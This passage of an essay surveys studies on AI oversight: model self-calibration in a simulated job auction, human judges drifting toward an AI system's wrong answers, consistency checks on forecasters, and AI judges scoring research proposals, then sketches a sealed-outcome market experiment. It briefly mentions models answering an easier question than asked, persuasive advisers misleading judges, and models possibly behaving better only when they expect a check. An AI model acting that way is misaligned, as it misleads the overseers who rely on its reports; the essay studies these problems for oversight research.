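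Traders also need to know how far to trust their own beliefs. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, asked six models to estimate their chance of fixing each of 93 software bugs, and compared the estimates with results from automated tests. They then simulated an auction in which each model's bid was the lowest payment at which it expected to break even:

bid = (computing cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p,

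where p is the model's stated chance of success and $2 is the penalty for failing. A model won the job if its bid was below a random limit between $0 and $1. Three of the models had exactly the same success rate.

| | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Jobs won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93% | 81% | 85% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
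| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 28% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% | 5% | $0.006 | $0.385 |

Leaving out computing costs, a stated chance of 93% leads to a bid of about $0.15, while 63% leads to a bid of about $1.16, which can never win. The correct 81% would have led to a bid of $0.48. These models were equally good at the job, but their shares of the work differed enormously because they rated themselves differently.

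Overconfidence helped Gemini here because most jobs were worth taking at an 81% success rate. In a market on harder tasks, it would lose Gemini money and eventually reduce its influence. An overconfident model would keep its influence on claims that never settle, because it would never take those losses.

Four of the six models predicted their results less accurately than a forecaster who always gave the average success rate. Telling each model how it had done on the other tasks reduced the average squared error of the estimates from 0.184 to 0.169, though profits hardly changed. But this remedy requires a record of settled tasks, which an overseer won't have for claims that nobody can check.

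### Judges who know what the model thinks

If the market pays according to a judge's opinion instead, the judge may lean towards the AI system's answer from the start. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this with 192 people. Each answered four hard questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They knew that the AI system was usually but not always right. Its original answers were right on three of each person's four questions.

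Participants answered alone, questioned the system for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer, which amounts to a very short debate.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the system | 55% |
| People afterwards, without the two arguments | 69% |
| People afterwards, with the two arguments | 73% |
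| The system alone | 75% |

The participants would have done better by copying the system's answers. Each participant had one question that the system initially answered wrong, and only 72 of the 192 got that question right. Even 72 overstates their performance, because in 20 of those cases the system had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

People who had read the paired arguments moved less towards the system's answer when it was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help. But the overall improvement wasn't statistically significant, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate than the other group's.

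In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's long answers by searching online. They became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong, so on some questions their opinions were converging on a mistake.

This is a concern for market making with a human judge. In the first study, people whose system was wrong ended up wrong about five times in eight, and a predictor trained on these judges would learn to predict their errors.

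Earlier experiments looked more promising. In one from 2022, people working with a model beat both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that participants did worse on factual questions if they talked to the model for more than one turn. Participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and copying the model on the rest, a strategy that becomes less useful as models learn more. Recchia and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer that was often wrong. Judges were less accurate with stronger advisers because they agreed with them more.

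The AI systems in Recchia and colleagues' experiments date from 2023. Current ones would make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot. The judges were people, though, and there is no reason to think people have become less biased since then.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Some errors can be detected without an outcome or a judge. If a model gives a probability of 0.50 to "this plan is safe" and 0.60 to "this plan is not safe", at least one of the numbers must be wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) measure such contradictions by treating each forecast as a price quoted by a logarithmic market maker and calculating the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the whole set.

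For a claim and its negation, with forecasts p and q, the guaranteed profit is

−2b × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

With b = 100, a trader who finds prices of 0.50 and 0.60, which should add up to 1, would move them to about 0.45 and 0.55 and make $1.02 whether or not the plan is safe. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to ten points away from 1, but a trader would make $5.71 by correcting them, because the logarithmic rule penalizes errors more heavily near 0 and 1.

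Paleka and colleagues ran ten kinds of consistency check on up to 14 forecasting setups, built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They used questions that had since resolved, so they could compare consistency with accuracy. In the table, a positive correlation means setups with fewer contradictions tended to make smaller forecasting errors.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
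|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did best. It requires that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equal the chance of both. For example, a model that gives a plan a 90% chance of passing review, and an 80% chance of causing no incident if it passes, should put the chance of both at 72%. A model can pass the negation check by subtracting a number from 1, but passing the conditional check takes some understanding of how the events are related.

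Part of the correlation exists because better models are better at both tasks. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with their forecasting errors, at 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined checks correlated slightly more strongly with forecasting error than the exam did, but the sample is small. Even if the 14 setups were independent, which they aren't, an observed correlation of 0.62 would be compatible with a true value between about 0.13 and 0.87.

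Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts more accurate by removing contradictions between them, but accuracy did not reliably improve. Their program asks the model related questions, finds the bets that would exploit inconsistencies in its answers, and replaces the original forecast with a corrected one. Repeating this up to four times made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it targeted, but not reliably on other checks.

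We should expect this from logical induction, since coherent prices can still be wrong. For example, a model that answers 0.50 to every question passes the negation check perfectly. An overseer could reasonably use consistency to choose between forecasters that nobody has trained on the checks. But consistency is much weaker evidence of accuracy once training rewards it.

Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that settle by the end of 2028. An overseer could write similar checks for claims that will never settle, such as whether a plan is safe and whether each of its parts is safe. The 2028 results should show whether consistency still correlates with accuracy when the outcome is years away, but they can't show this for claims with no outcome.

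### When expert opinion is the only yardstick

Nobody will learn which of two research proposals was better unless someone carries out both, and perhaps not even then. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore measured how often models agree with experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 prompts. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each prompt. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores.

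Researchers from different pairs often disagreed. They preferred the same proposal 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, so talking did not by itself bring the pairs closer together. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for scores in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only those scores, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time on the 92 pairs of proposals that remained.

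These figures also count against peer prediction, which rewards reviewers for matching each other. On the unfiltered scores, an honest researcher would have matched a colleague only slightly more than half the time. Copies of a language model might match each other much more often, but partly because they share biases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. If every copy saw the proposals in the same order, they would all lean the same way, and peer prediction would reward them for agreeing.

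Models did poorly on the final 92 pairs, scoring from about 41% to 60%, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The best was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on proposals written for different prompts. When both proposals answered the same prompt, models tended to reward the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, but there were only 18 pairs. This tendency looks like the problem of agents answering an easier question than the one the overseer asked.

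A low score doesn't necessarily mean bad judgment, because the answer key consists of opinions. If the ten researchers share a preference for fashionable methods, a model that judges methods on their merits will lose points. One reader of *TASTE*, who asked about web search, also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form "a considered opinion". The benchmark keeps the proposals on which experts are confident and tend to agree, but an overseer most needs help with those they disagree on.

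*SoundnessBench* (2026) shows how much an AI judge's verdict can depend on its prompt. It contains 1,099 research proposals labeled using reviewers' soundness scores, and experts separately judged a subset by reading only the proposals. On that subset, Llama 3.3 70B accepted every sound proposal but caught only 5% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 56% of the unsound ones but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. If such a model judged an oversight market, the wording of its prompt could affect the final price more than anything the traders found.

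### An experiment with hidden outcomes

A better test would give AI traders something to gain, make sure the truth can't affect their pay, and compare their prices with the truth on difficult claims. The urn experiments did most of this, but with people and on easy questions. The market-making experiment used models, but it involved no money and the questions were familiar.

The claims would need existing outcomes that no model could have read. They could come from unpublished replications, finished experiments whose results are still private, and programs with a deliberately planted subtle flaw. One team would keep the outcomes sealed while another built the market. The builders would have to fix the budgets, prompts and stopping rule before the outcomes were opened. Otherwise they could adjust the design until the prices matched the outcomes, which nobody can do for a claim that never settles.

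The same models would then study the same evidence under different payment rules.

| How the models earn money | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The outcome | How much the traders can find out when the truth pays |
| The closing price, after a random stop | What the market loses without an outcome |
| A judge's opinion after hearing arguments | How much the judge's errors matter |
| A flat fee for separate answers, which the experimenters average | Whether trading adds anything |

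Only traders in the outcome group would learn the results of earlier rounds. The experimenters could tell everyone the true rules, including that researchers will later check the outcomes, provided this check can't change anyone's pay in the other groups. A further group could trade on the same claims without being told about the check, in case models behave better when they expect one.

Each market should run several times, with different starting budgets and a different order of trading. Price movement in the last rounds would measure convergence, the spread of final prices across runs would measure uniqueness, and the error of those prices against the sealed outcomes would measure soundness. If a flawed plan with a correct value of $0 ended at $0.84, $0.85 and $0.86 in three runs, the market would look stable and reproducible, but its squared error would be about 0.72, compared with 0.25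 for a guess of 0.50.

The experiment would have to be large. With *TASTE*'s 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so it would be hard to distinguish a good mechanism from a mediocre one. A thousand claims would reduce the margin to about 3 points.

Someone can settle every claim in such an experiment, so the experiment can't fully reproduce the case of an overseer facing claims that nobody can settle. The experimenters could get closer by ranking the claims by how hard they were to settle, or by how much experts disagreed about them beforehand. If the price errors grew steadily along that scale, an overseer should expect even larger errors on claims that nobody can settle. If the errors stayed flat, trusting the market a little beyond the claims that can be checked would be more reasonable. For value judgments, no amount of work would produce a sealed answer to compare the prices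 with.
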